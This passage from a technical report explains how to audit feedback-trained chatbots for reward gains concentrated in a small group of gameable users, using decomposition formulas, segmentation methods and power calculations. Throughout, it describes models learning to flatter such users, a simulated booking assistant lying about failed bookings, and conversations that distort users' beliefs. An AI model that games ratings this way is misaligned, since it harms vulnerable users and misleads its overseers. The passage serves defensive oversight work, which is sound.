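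The concentration ratio also rises, from 24 to about 37, because the group still makes up 2% of users. The new ratio is the product of two factors. Approval in the small group rose about 12.4 times as much as the average over all ratings, and its members rate three times as often as the average user.

The pooled approval rate is total thumbs-up divided by total ratings, while the user-weighted rate is the average of users' individual approval rates. The biostatisticians Keiding and Clayton draw the same distinction, between a ratio of averages and an average of ratios, when they explain why statisticians have compared rates in different ways.

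An audit should report both versions because each can miss something important. If training counts every rating equally, the per-rating version is closer to the training incentive. In this example, exploiting the small group adds 2.70 points to mean reward per rating, three times the per-user figure. But if the gameable users rarely rate anything, the per-rating version can miss them. If the 2% gave only 0.5% of all ratings, they would supply about 18% of the per-rating gain but still 48% of the per-user gain. The same people would be at risk, and a developer who looked only at pooled ratings would be less likely to notice.

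A large gap between the two versions is worth investigating because it means that people who rate unusually often or unusually rarely account for much of the result. The auditor can then check whether a few prolific raters produced a whole segment's gain.

Training may also use weights that match neither version. Hearts appeared on about 0.1% of messages in Meta's chatbot, but Han and colleagues raised them to 10% of the examples used to train their reward model. Someone who often gave hearts therefore made up a far larger share of the training data than of the chatbot's traffic. A developer who keeps rater identifiers with the training data could calculate each segment's share of the positive examples and use those shares as a third set of weights.

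The auditor must also decide how to treat messages that nobody rated. Meta's heart rate divides hearts by all messages, whereas a thumbs-up rate usually ignores unrated ones. If the small group likes the new model so much that its members click twice as often, a rate per message counts the extra clicks as a rise in reward within the segment. With a rate per rating, those clicks increase the group's share of ratings, so they also add to the composition effect. Either measure works if the auditor uses it for both checkpoints, but switching between them can move a large part of the gain from one sum to the other.

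### When the mix of raters changes

The small group's share was constant in both versions of the example. In practice, people whom a model flatters may come back more often and rate more of what they see. Suppose the small group's share of ratings rises from 6% at the old checkpoint to 10% at the new one, with the same approval rates as before. Mean approval goes from 59.4% to 64.4%, and the formula splits the gain of 5 points as follows:

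| Part of the gain, in points (invented figures) | Most users | Small group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-segment gain | 0.92 | 3.60 | 4.52 |
| Composition effect | −2.42 | 2.90 | 0.48 |

The two composition figures mean nothing separately because they depend on where the reward scale has its zero. If the developer added 1 to every reward, which shouldn't affect any conclusion, the figures would become −6.42 and 6.90, but their total would still be 0.48. Riffe and colleagues warn that only the total composition effect has a clear meaning, although each group's contribution to the within-segment effect can be interpreted alone. When the mix has changed, the auditor should therefore take a segment's share of the gain from the within-segment row and report the composition effect as a single number.

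Even the total composition effect depends on which rewards the auditor uses to value each change in share. The formula uses the average of the old and new rewards. Using only the old rewards would give −0.40 points, because the small group used to be less satisfied than everyone else, while using only the new rewards would give +1.36. The average is a reasonable compromise, but an effect whose sign depends on this choice needs a closer look.

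Kitagawa also described a three-part version that shows where the disagreement comes from. It measures each change using the old checkpoint's figures and puts the remainder into an interaction term. Here the rise in approval at the old shares contributes 3.64 points, the change in shares at the old approval rates contributes −0.40, and the interaction contributes 1.76. The interaction is large because the group whose approval jumped also began to supply more of the ratings. An auditor looking for exploitation should want to see this term, since the two-part formula splits it equally between the within-segment gain and the composition effect.

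The composition effect can also be a real effect of the new model, which may cause gameable people to rate more often. An A/B test helps to establish whether it does. Random assignment gives both versions nearly the same mix of users, so if the auditor fixes the segments beforehand, a large difference in the mix of ratings is probably due to the model. If a developer instead compares this month's ratings with last month's, the change could also come from a marketing campaign, a school holiday or a new group of customers.

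Sharma and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions rose over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The six subject areas with the highest rates grew, but the rates also rose within those areas, so a shift toward riskier subjects couldn't explain the whole trend.

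That study measured the rate of flagged conversations instead of a reward, and it grouped the conversations by subject. It follows the same reasoning as the formula, but the researchers compared trends instead of calculating how many points each part contributed. They also found that high-risk subjects tended to be more popular in the months when their flag rates were higher, which is the kind of joint movement an interaction term measures.

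Reward can still rise within a segment because the people in it changed. Signs of vulnerability became more common in the ratings data over the same period, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable, had become more willing to say so, or had changed as a group. They suggest that the group could change as models improve, because fewer people leave feedback about basic failures and conversations about personal troubles make up more of the feedback that remains. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, describes a similar limit of the Oaxaca-Blinder method, which is that the part of a gap not explained by differences in recorded traits also includes the effects of anything the researchers didn't observe.

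New models could also have contributed to the trend. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months. An audit of two checkpoints running side by side would be more likely to separate the model's effect from a gradual change in its users.

### Why shares of the gain can mislead

A segment's share of the gain is easy to understand when every segment gains, but it can become absurd when some segments lose. In the table below, every user has equal weight, the small group's approval always rises from 50% to 95%, and only the change among the other 98% of users varies.

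| Change among most users (invented) | Overall gain | Small group's contribution | Small group's share of the gain | Concentration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 1 point | 1.88 points | 0.90 points | 48% | 24 |
| None | 0.90 points | 0.90 points | 100% | 50 |
| Down 0.9 points | 0.018 points | 0.90 points | 5,000% | 2,500 |
| Down 1 point | −0.08 points | 0.90 points | −1,125% | −563 |

The small group's result is the same in all four rows. Between the third and fourth rows, the result for everyone else differs by a tenth of a point, which changes the ratio from a very large positive number to a large negative one. An automatic alarm for any ratio above 10 would go off in the third row but not in the fourth.

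So any report should give the contribution in points first, and add the share and the ratio only when the overall gain is comfortably larger than its margin of error. It also helps to total the rising and falling segments separately. In the last row, the small group accounts for all of the 0.90 points gained, and everyone else accounts for the 0.98 points lost.

For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't skip a checkpoint just because its average barely moved. A developer might add a safety reward that makes the model slightly less popular with most people and much more popular with a few, and the dashboard would show no change in the average.

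The concentration ratio has no natural threshold for concern either. If no segment loses, the highest possible ratio is 50 for 2% of users and 4 for a quarter of users, so the same ratio means different things for segments of different sizes. A poorly drawn segment can also dilute the ratio. If the 2% in the original example were grouped with another 8% who are ordinary users, the combined segment would supply 52% of the gain and have a ratio of only 5.2. An auditor who investigated only ratios above 10 would miss the exploit.

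### A cumulative curve of gain by user

To define segments, the auditor has to guess who is affected. The auditor can instead sort individual users by how much their approval rose, add up their gains from the largest down, and plot the running total against the percentage of users counted. If everyone gained equally, the curve would be a straight line. In the original example, it would climb to 48% of the gain within the first 2% of users and then run straight to 100%. A sharp bend like that would reveal a small group that the auditor hadn't thought to define.

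Real ratings produce a bend even when no user's approval rate has changed. Suppose every user approves of 60% of replies at both checkpoints and gives one rating at each. By chance, 24% of users will go from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, and another 24% will go the other way. If the auditor sorts users by apparent gain, the first 24% will seem to add 24 points to the average, and the last 24% will seem to remove them. The auditor would then mistake the first group for users who had really gained.

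One remedy is to split each user's ratings at random into two halves, rank users by their gain in the first half, and measure their gains in the second. Users who ranked high only by luck will gain no more in the second half than those who ranked low, so if the high-ranked users still gain more, the concentration is real. This standard statistical precaution requires at least two ratings from each person at each checkpoint, which restricts the curve to fairly active raters. Because few messages receive any rating, those raters may be a small fraction of users.

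The curve is also limited in an A/B test, because each person normally sees only one version and so has no before-and-after gain. The auditor can instead sort people by something known before the test, such as how often they used to give a thumbs-up, and compare the two versions at each point along that ranking. But then the auditor again has to guess which trait matters.

### Published breakdowns

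Developers sometimes publish results for parts of their user base. Han and colleagues' breakdown of hearts by use case is the closest to this audit, but one person can use a chatbot for both role-play and recipes, so the breakdown can't show whether the same few people supplied the extra hearts.

Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations consistently received more thumbs-up across subject areas. This makes it less likely that the result arose only because people who discuss certain subjects, such as relationships, rate generously. It doesn't rule out differences between people who discuss the same subject.

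*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from outside chatbots of harm to one part of a product. Meta used reinforcement learning to choose how Instagram and Facebook should respond to suspected automated activity, for instance by blocking a request or showing a puzzle. After seeing signs that the system was too strict on the mobile website, the team added another measure of user experience, and the number of users leaving fell by 68%. These users were not supplying ratings, and the problem was a loss instead of a suspicious gain. But the example suggests that a system trained to balance overall harms and benefits can treat one segment badly, and that changing what it optimises can help.

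Averages for a whole product are much less informative. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes a video recommendation system trained partly on live user feedback at the Chinese company Kuaishou. Its headline result is that people spent 0.467% more time in the main app than with the previous version, and 0.741% more in the Lite app. An increase of about 23% among only 2% of the main app's users would produce the first figure, if those users had previously spent an average amount of time in the app. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average alone is not enough to distinguish it from everyone staying slightly longer.

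These published figures sort results by subject, use case, app or device type, all of which a company can record without judging anyone's vulnerability. None of them groups people by how easily a model can game them.

### Exploits that leave no concentration

The decomposition can find an exploit only if the exploit raises some people's ratings more than others'. The simulated booking assistant's lies about failed bookings, for example, would fool a careful customer as easily as a gullible one. If approval rose from 60% to 75% in every segment, each segment's share of the gain would equal its share of users, and every concentration ratio would be 1. The audit would give the same result for a model that had learned to make bookings properly.

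If only some people use the booking feature, splitting users by feature would show a gain concentrated among those who do. That might usefully prompt someone to read the booking conversations, but the concentration would reflect who makes bookings rather than who is easy to deceive.

The farewells that Meta's model learned may be a milder case. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and both models trained to get hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues don't report how those changes affected different groups of users. Because the habit is so general, it could easily get a few more hearts from every segment.

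To catch a uniform exploit, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on differences between raters. For bookings, the developer could compare the model's claims with the booking tool's records. For other tasks, the developer could apply an independent quality score to a random sample of all conversations, including those from segments with ordinary ratios.

The audit can also miss an old exploit. It measures change between two checkpoints, so if the earlier one already flattered the small group, the later one may show no gain there. Frequent releases can also hide an exploit. If the small group's 45-point rise took place over 50 releases, each would add only 0.018 points to average approval, too little to distinguish from ordinary noise. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo's *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* gives a version of the decomposition for averages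 that change continuously over time. For a model retrained every few hours, a simpler precaution is to compare each release with both the previous release and a fixed checkpoint from before training on user feedback began.

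## Choosing segments when gameability is not recorded

Product logs don't record gameability, and an auditor almost never sees the same person rate both a flattering reply and an honest one. Williams and colleagues knew which of their simulated users were gameable because they had written the rating instructions. With real people, the auditor has to group users by something else. The options are traits fixed in advance, a classifier that reads conversations, each person's past ratings, and an automated search.

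### Traits, topics and stored memory

The simplest method is to list user traits before looking at any ratings, then group users by them. Developers already record many such traits. When Nie and colleagues chose conversations for training, they balanced them by region, language, length and what the user was trying to do. An auditor could reuse those categories, assigning each person to the activity they used most before the newer checkpoint. The auditor should compare changes in approval rather than levels, because the usual balance of positive and negative feedback varies by activity. At Meta, it differed so much between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation that a reward model could predict ratings from the activity instead of the reply.

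Groups based on country or feature use are easy to explain, and nobody can adjust them afterwards to get a better result. But there is little reason to expect gameable raters to live in one country or use one feature. If 2% of users in every country are gameable, a breakdown by country shows the same gain in every row.

A more promising list starts from what the policy can see about each user, much of which is already stored if the product has memory. The auditor can save a copy of each user's memory from before the newer checkpoint, extract recurring items (an occupation, a recent bereavement), and compare the reward gains of users with and without each item. The list should include harmless-looking items, since one of the simulated models targeted users by favourite colour.

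Keeping everything produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 items at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will look significant even when nothing has changed. A stricter threshold removes most of these false alarms but also makes a real effect in a small group harder to detect. Stored memory also omits any cue that appears only during the conversation.

### Classifiers that read conversations

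An auditor could instead have a language model read conversations and flag people who seem easy to influence. Sharma and colleagues built something close to this. They used a four-level scale, from none to severe, to score conversations for vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and a tendency to treat it as an authority. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations of negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, scored the rest against written descriptions of each level. Signs that a distortion had actually taken hold were most strongly associated with attachment and with treating the chatbot as an authority, so an auditor who looked only for people in distress would probably miss some of those at risk.

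These scores describe single conversations, but an audit needs to classify users. Flagging every user who has at least one flagged conversation mostly finds heavy users. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of conversations, a user with five conversations has a 5% chance of a false flag, while a user with 100 has a 63% chance. Scoring the same number of conversations from each user avoids this.

The classifier's errors matter more when the target group is small. Opus came within one level of the human rating in over 95% of test cases, but one level separates moderate from severe. The screening step missed a little over a tenth of conversations with any moderate or severe sign. The authority classifier also flagged some users who had ordered the chatbot to call them "Master", which is the reverse of what it was meant to find.

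Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 6.5% of users, of whom only a quarter are gameable. If approval rises by 45 points among gameable users and by 1 point among the rest, as in the earlier illustration, the flagged segment gains about 12 points. The exploit is still detectable, but only with many more ratings.

Even a perfect classifier of vulnerability would not measure gameability. The simulated nurse with a lottery habit was clearly vulnerable, but she rewarded honesty. The classifier would also miss a cheerful, stable person who gives a thumbs-up whenever the chatbot praises their poetry.

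### Rating history

Past ratings come closer to the definition of gameability because they record what a person has rewarded. The auditor can take ratings from before the training under review and calculate each user's generosity, the share of rated replies they approved. A better measure is how often the user approved replies with poor independent quality scores, especially flattering or misleading ones.

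A well-behaved old model provides few such replies. If 1% of its replies were flattering and a user rated 50 replies, the auditor would expect to find an average of only 0.5 flattering ones. Disagreement with an independent score is also weak evidence, because much ordinary disagreement is a matter of taste or noise. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies. The team's trained reward models agreed with a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, compared with at least 71% when all three annotators had agreed.

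Meta's reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations, so when the team selected low-scoring prompts, role-play and romantic prompts were over-represented by a factor of four. An auditor who used such scores directly would mistake people who enjoy long role-plays for people who approve of bad replies. Comparing each reply with other replies to the same prompt reduces the problem.

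When each person has given only a few ratings, extreme histories are mostly luck. The standard remedy is empirical-Bayes shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate towards the population average, most strongly for people with the least data. *PEBS* (2026) applies it to individual raters to calibrate reward models, arguing that a model trained on pooled ratings fits an average rater who matches no actual annotator. For example, if average approval is 60% and the auditor gives that average the weight of ten ratings, someone with three approvals out of three gets an estimate of (3 + 6)/13, or 69%, while someone with 100 out of 100 gets 96%.

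Even with shrinkage, the auditor needs separate batches of old ratings for sorting users and for measuring their baseline approval. Suppose every user has a fixed 60% chance of approving any reply, and the auditor defines "harsh raters" as those who approved at most three of their last ten. About 5% of users qualify by chance, and their approval in those ten ratings averages 27%. If the auditor uses the same ratings as the baseline, their return to 60% at the next checkpoint appears as a gain of 33 points, though no user has changed. An A/B test also avoids this error, because harsh raters' approval returns to 60% in both arms.

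Researchers have also tried to summarise a rater's reliability in a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each annotator a "rationality" parameter, which is higher for people whose choices follow the shared reward more closely. The review notes that this number stays fixed across contexts, whereas a person might be strict about code and gullible about relationship advice. The number may also fail to help an audit distinguish raters who consistently prefer flattery from raters who click at random. Both depart from the shared reward, so both could get low values, but only those who prefer flattery push training in a harmful direction.

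### Letting an algorithm search for groups

If nobody knows which traits matter, an algorithm can search for them. Causal trees, which Susan Athey and Guido Imbens introduced in 2016, work well with A/B tests. The algorithm splits users in two by whichever recorded trait best separates those who gained a lot from those who gained little, then splits each group again until the groups reach a minimum size. Stefan Wager and Athey extended the idea to causal forests, which average many trees grown on random subsets of the data to estimate the gain for each combination of traits.

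Slice-finding methods search for kinds of input on which a model makes unusually many mistakes. An auditor can also use them to find user segments by replacing the error rate with reward gain. The groups they return may overlap, such as new users and night-time users. Contributions from overlapping groups don't add up to the whole gain, so the auditor has to split the users into non-overlapping groups before using the decomposition.

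These methods can only combine the traits they receive, and the minimum group size also limits them. If every group must contain at least 5% of users, a gameable 2% of users can make up at most 40% of any group, so the 45-point rise shrinks to about 19 points at best.

A bigger danger is that, as with the cumulative curve, the search will find a group whether or not one exists. Suppose each user gives 10 ratings at the old checkpoint and 10 at the new one, and always approves of 60% of replies. The standard deviation of a user's observed change is

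√(0.6 × 0.4/10 + 0.6 × 0.4/10) ≈ 0.22

or 22 points. In a bell curve, the top 2% lie on average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. The 2% of users with the largest observed gains will therefore seem to have gained 0.22 × 2.42, or about 53 points, from noise alone. That is more than the 45 points gained by the exploited group in the illustration.

Searching by traits instead of ranking individuals reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the auditor tried 1,000 random groups of 200 such users and reported the one with the largest gain, that gain would still be about 5 points.

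### Finding groups on one half of the data and measuring on the other

The split-half remedy for the cumulative curve also works here. The auditor chooses the segments using one half of the data and estimates their gains using only the other half. Athey and Imbens call a tree "honest" when it uses separate data for these two steps.

When a rule about traits defines a segment, such as "new users who mention a divorce", the auditor can set aside half of the users and apply the rule to them later. When the segment is a list of particular people, the auditor has to split each person's ratings into two halves. All ratings from one conversation should stay in the same half, because a good mood may have affected every one of them.

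The table shows what happens when an auditor splits each user's 20 ratings in half, picks the 2% of users with the largest gains in one half, and measures the same users in the other. The figures are calculated from invented approval rates.

| What really happened | Gain in the search half | Gain in the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's approval changed | About 70 points | 0 |
| 2% of users gained 45 points, and everyone else gained 1 | About 74 points | About 9 points |

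The search half looks nearly the same in both cases. The exploit shows up in the other half, but at a fifth of its true size, because about four in five of the people selected were ordinary users selected because of noise in their ratings. Splitting the data protects against a false finding but doesn't identify the right people. More ratings per person would help, as would looking for traits that the selected people share.

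This protection works only once, because an auditor who adjusts the segments after a disappointing result and measures again on the same half is now using that half to choose segments too. The next A/B test can supply fresh data.

### Hidden types of rater

A latent-class or mixture model can also search for segments without recorded traits. It assumes that the population contains a few hidden types of rater, each with its own preferences. A common way to fit the model is to alternate between guessing each rater's type from their choices and re-estimating each type's preferences from the raters assigned to it. *MiCRo* (2025) models preferences as a mixture in which the weight of each type depends on the prompt, and the developer sets the number of types by hand. With only three or four types, the model would probably capture widespread differences, such as a taste for short or long replies,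 and absorb a gameable 2% of raters into a larger type.

The data may not contain enough information to recover the types. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) relays a result by Qin and colleagues that choices between two replies cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identification requires rankings of three or more replies. For example, suppose 60% of choices favour reply A over reply B. Each person might choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always choose A and the rest always choose B. One choice per person cannot distinguish these cases. If each person compared the replies twice, they would agree with themselves 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second. A persistent rater identifier should therefore help, although users rarely face the same pair of replies twice.

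Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the problem more generally. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity. They prove that a standard reward model trained on pairwise choices ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives, which takes little account of how strongly anyone feels. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to omit a grant for low-income students because most of its users come from richer families. With invented numbers, if the information is worth 10 to the poorest 20% of users and −1 to everyone else, its average value is 1.2, but 80% of users vote against it.

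A pooled reward model can completely hide a minority that is poorly served or gameable, so the auditor has to return to the individual ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that the opposite approach, catering to people with the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous.

Their proposed detector, distributional preference learning, makes the reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of one score. In the simpler version, each reply has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the model predicts that reply a beats reply b with probability

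Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A statistic called r² then gives the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between replies. A low value suggests that something unrecorded is influencing the ratings. The team tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 when the team combined them without saying which was which.

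This was an easy test, because each kind of judgment made up half of the data. A group of 2% produces only about 8% as much variance as an even split with the same difference in scores, so it would barely show in an overall r². The spread for an individual reply is more useful. A reply that flatters someone who has just said they trust the chatbot completely might divide raters sharply, even if most replies don't. The method doesn't label people, so the auditor would list the most divisive replies and then check whether the same people keep approving of them.

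Spreads from two checkpoints may not be comparable. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairwise choices don't fix the scale. In the formula above, doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a larger spread in a newly trained reward model may reflect only a change of scale. The paper proposes adding two "anchors", the probabilities that a reply's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. The r² statistic doesn't have this scale problem, because the same doubling leaves it unchanged.

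### Segments that training has altered

Whatever the method, a segment should depend only on information from before the newer checkpoint. Suppose an auditor instead defines frequent raters by how often people rate during an A/B test. The old version has 1,000 frequent raters with 60% approval. The new version also has 1,000 with 60% approval, plus 200 people who have always approved of 95% of replies and now rate often enough to be included. Approval among frequent raters rises from 60% to almost 66% only because the segment's membership has changed.

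Classifiers can introduce the same error, because what users write depends on what the model has just told them. In most of the clusters that Sharma and colleagues examined for distorted beliefs, the problem escalated over the conversation as users sought validation, received it and built on it. A model that encourages dependence would therefore create more people who look dependent. If many of these new cases were mild, the average gain in the "dependent" segment could fall while the harm spread. The classifier should be applied to conversations from before the new model or, in an A/B test, to each person's first message after joining, before the new model has replied.

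*Users as Annotators* (2025) addresses a more formal version of the problem by estimating how attentive each user is from that user's own choices. The method mostly assumes that a parameter describing the model is the same for every user. If the parameter can vary freely between users, the data generally cannot identify the quantities the method needs. A policy that targets some of its users may create that variation. Assigning users to known groups, each with its own parameter, restores the guarantee that these quantities can be identified, but only as every group becomes very large.

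When a developer has released many checkpoints trained on user feedback, earlier checkpoints may have shaped even last month's user behaviour, so the safest records are those from before the first of these releases. New users have no such records. They need their own segment, because leaving them out would hide any exploit that works on them.

### Who chooses to rate

Neither the users who rate replies nor the replies they rate are random samples. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to the clarifying questions it asked. Users also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, where flattery and warm goodbyes are common. Sharma and colleagues caution that their feedback data differs from general traffic and may over-represent problematic conversations.

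The thumbs-up rate can rise without more users being pleased if pleased users start rating more often. Suppose 60% of replies please the user, and users rate 2% of the replies that please them and 1% of the others. The thumbs-up rate among rated replies is then 75%. If a new, warmer model leads pleased users to rate 4% of the time, the thumbs-up rate rises to 86%, even though the share of pleased users has not increased. A developer can check for this by asking for ratings on a small random sample of replies, although some people will ignore the request. Statistical weighting can correct for differences in recorded traits, but not for an unrecorded one such as gameability.

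If a policy learns from a few frequent raters to flatter people who mention a divorce, it may also flatter divorced users who have never rated a reply. An auditor can check the quality of the replies those users receive by segmenting on traits, stored memory or conversations, but not by segmenting on rating history, because they have none.

### Privacy limits

A list of people who seem lonely, suicidal or easily led is dangerous to keep because it could leak or a sales team could use it. European data protection law gives health information special protection, which may extend to a model's prediction about someone's mental state. But deleting conversations can remove data the audit needs. Anthropic keeps standard chats for a limited period and rated ones for longer, so a user's unrated history may be gone by the time a suspicious gain appears. A developer would need to assign segments while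 the data still exists, store only a coded label, and keep that label out of the policy's inputs so the policy can't use it to target users.

Aggregate analysis reduces the exposure. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool that uses language models to classify and summarise conversations, groups similar summaries into clusters, and gives researchers a description of each cluster instead of the chats. Their 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe signs of vulnerability formed 562 clusters, averaging about 56 conversations each. But the researchers found that the descriptions sometimes misrepresented the conversations. Clustering individual conversations also doesn't show when several came from the same rater, but counting the distinct raters in each cluster would, without identifying them.

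Minimum group sizes, a common privacy rule, make small groups especially hard to audit. Suppose each arm of an A/B test has 100,000 users, 1% of them rate anything, and the developer reports only groups with at least 50 raters. If 2% of the raters are gameable, there are 20 in each arm, so even a segment that contained exactly those raters would be left out of the report. Merging it with a larger segment would dilute the gain. Pooling several weeks of data could bring the group above the minimum, but the exploit would continue in the meantime. Alternatively, the developer could run the whole decomposition inside the protected system and apply the minimum only to the results that leave it. The system could then alert the developer that a small group has an unusual gain, without revealing anything else about its members.

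## How many ratings the audit needs

Few users rate anything, and the segments most worth checking are small, so an audit can easily have too little data to find a real problem. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists, and statisticians usually aim for 80%. Comparisons of language models often fall short of this. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, cites a finding by Card and colleagues that standard test sets are too small to reliably detect many of the differences that papers report as significant. An audit of a segment with 2% of users has only a fiftieth of the product's ratings.

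### Ratings needed from one segment

The auditor wants to know whether approval rose more in a segment than among everyone else. Call the gap between the two gains δ. Suppose the segment's members approve of a share p of replies and give n ratings at each checkpoint. Each measured approval rate then has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. The segment's gain is the difference between two such rates, so its variance is 2p(1 − p)/n and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Everyone else supplies so many more ratings that the error in their gain hardly matters.

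To limit false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, the auditor flags only measured gaps of more than 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, the real gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that bar, because a bell curve falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. So δ has to equal 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

The table uses p = 0.6 and a segment that gives 2% of all ratings. The 44-point gap comes from the running example, where approval rises by 45 points in the small group and by 1 point elsewhere.

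| Gap (invented) | Segment ratings needed at each checkpoint | Total ratings needed at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 44 points | about 20 | about 1,000 |
| 10 points | about 376 | about 18,800 |
| 2 points | about 9,400 | about 470,000 |

The first row is a rough estimate, since a bell curve is a poor approximation with only 20 ratings. The same formula works for an A/B test, with the two versions in place of the two checkpoints.

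Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap quadruples the ratings needed. Exploitation is therefore harder to detect early, when the gap is still small. In the earlier example of a 45-point rise spread over 50 releases, the small group gains 0.9 points per release. Comparing each release with the one before would take about 46,000 segment ratings per checkpoint, or 2.3 million in total. Comparing the latest release with a fixed early checkpoint takes only about 376 segment ratings once the gap reaches 10 points, but by then the model has been exploiting people for 11 releases.

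An auditor who finds no significant gap should report the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected. With p = 0.6, that is about 19 percentage points for 100 segment ratings, 6 points for 1,000 and 2 points for 10,000, so a nonsignificant result from 100 ratings is almost no reassurance.

Small samples also make detected gaps look larger than they are. With 100 segment ratings, a measured gap must be at least 13.6 points to count as significant. If the real gap is 10 points, the test detects it about 30% of the time, and the measured gap is then at least 3.6 points too large.

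When the signal is as rare as a heart emoji, the variance roughly equals the rate, so the auditor replaces 2p(1 − p) with the sum of the two rates. Detecting Meta's rise from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages would take about 228,000 messages from each version. If every user's rate rose by the same 28%, detecting the rise within a 2% segment would take that many messages from the segment alone, or about 11.4 million messages from each version across all users.

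But if the 2% had supplied all 28 extra hearts, their own rate would have risen from 100 to 1,500 per 100,000, and roughly 640 of their messages from each version would be enough to detect the increase. An auditor who knew which users to look at would need only 32,000 messages per version in total.

### Watching only the average

If the auditor doesn't know who belongs to the group and watches only the overall mean, a 10-point rise among 2% of raters raises that mean by 0.2 points. Detecting that takes about 940,000 ratings at each checkpoint, 50 times as many as when the segment is known. The effect is 50 times smaller, which multiplies the ratings needed by 2,500, but the auditor can use every rating instead of one in 50, so the total grows only 50-fold. In general, not knowing the segment multiplies the ratings needed by one divided by the segment's share of raters.

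Testing a known segment instead of the overall mean saves more ratings when the group is smaller. If gameable raters gave one rating in 300, matching the rate of severe vulnerability that Sharma and colleagues found, the audit would need about 113,000 ratings in total to detect a 10-point gap by testing a known segment, and about 34 million by testing the overall mean.

Even 34 million ratings would not identify the cause, because a model that improved approval by 0.2 points for everyone would move the mean as much as one that exploited 2% of raters to raise their approval by 10 points.

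### Whether a sample includes anyone gameable

The audit first needs a sample that includes some of the users at risk. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of n users misses all of them with probability 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 149 users. For a group of one in 300, the same threshold requires 898 users. The required sample size is approximately three divided by the group's share.

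These are minimums for including one gameable person, who might not rate anything. To be 95% sure of including at least 20 gameable people, the auditor would need about 1,400 users. A panel of ten testers drawn at random from the user base would have an 18% chance of including at least one.

### Imperfect segment labels

The basic formula assumes that everyone in the segment is gameable. Let q be the segment's precision, the share of its ratings that come from gameable raters. The other members reduce the gap from δ to about qδ, so the auditor needs about 1/q² times as many ratings from the segment.

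For the earlier illustrative classifier, q is about 1/4, so the auditor needs 16 times as many flagged ratings, or about 6,000 instead of 376 for a 10-point gap. The total number of ratings needed rises only about fivefold, from 18,800 with perfect labels to about 93,000, because the classifier flags 6.5% of users instead of 2%. That is still a tenth of the 940,000 needed for the overall mean, so even a poor classifier can save a lot of data.

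### Several ratings from one person

The formula also assumes that every rating is an independent piece of evidence. In practice, a generous user gives one thumbs-up after another, and the second says less than the first. If each user gives m ratings and any two ratings from the same user have a correlation of ρ, the auditor has to multiply the number of ratings by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

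With m = 5 ratings per person and an invented ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the audit needs about 677 ratings from 135 people instead of 376 independent ratings. Collecting more ratings from the same people soon stops helping, because at this correlation even a million ratings from one user are equivalent to only about five independent ones.

Uneven participation increases the design effect. Suppose 90 users give one rating each and 10 users give 41 each. The average is still five ratings per user, but those 10 users supply 410 of the 500 ratings. The auditor should replace the average, m, with the sum of the squared rating counts divided by the sum of the counts. Here that is 33.8, which gives a design effect of about 7.6.

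An audit that treats repeated ratings from the same user as independent will underestimate its standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines make the same kind of mistake and report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would require a sample 2.8 to 6.3 times as large, though the finding concerns tests of language models, not user ratings. One remedy is to resample whole users instead of single ratings when estimating the error, much as *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

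### Following the same users

The audit can also need fewer ratings if the same people rate both checkpoints. The auditor can then subtract each person's old approval from their new approval, which removes any generosity that stays constant. In the simplest case, a factor of 1 − ρ, or 0.8, replaces the design effect of 1.8, and the audit needs about 300 ratings per checkpoint, from 60 people, instead of 677.

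*A Calibrated Instrument* also reports a result by Wang that paired analysis, in which two models answer the same questions, can be several times more powerful than an unpaired comparison. The gain will usually be smaller in an audit than in the simplest case, because people react differently to a new model, especially if it targets some of them, and pairing doesn't cancel those differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas an audit needs, for comparisons that are both paired and clustered.

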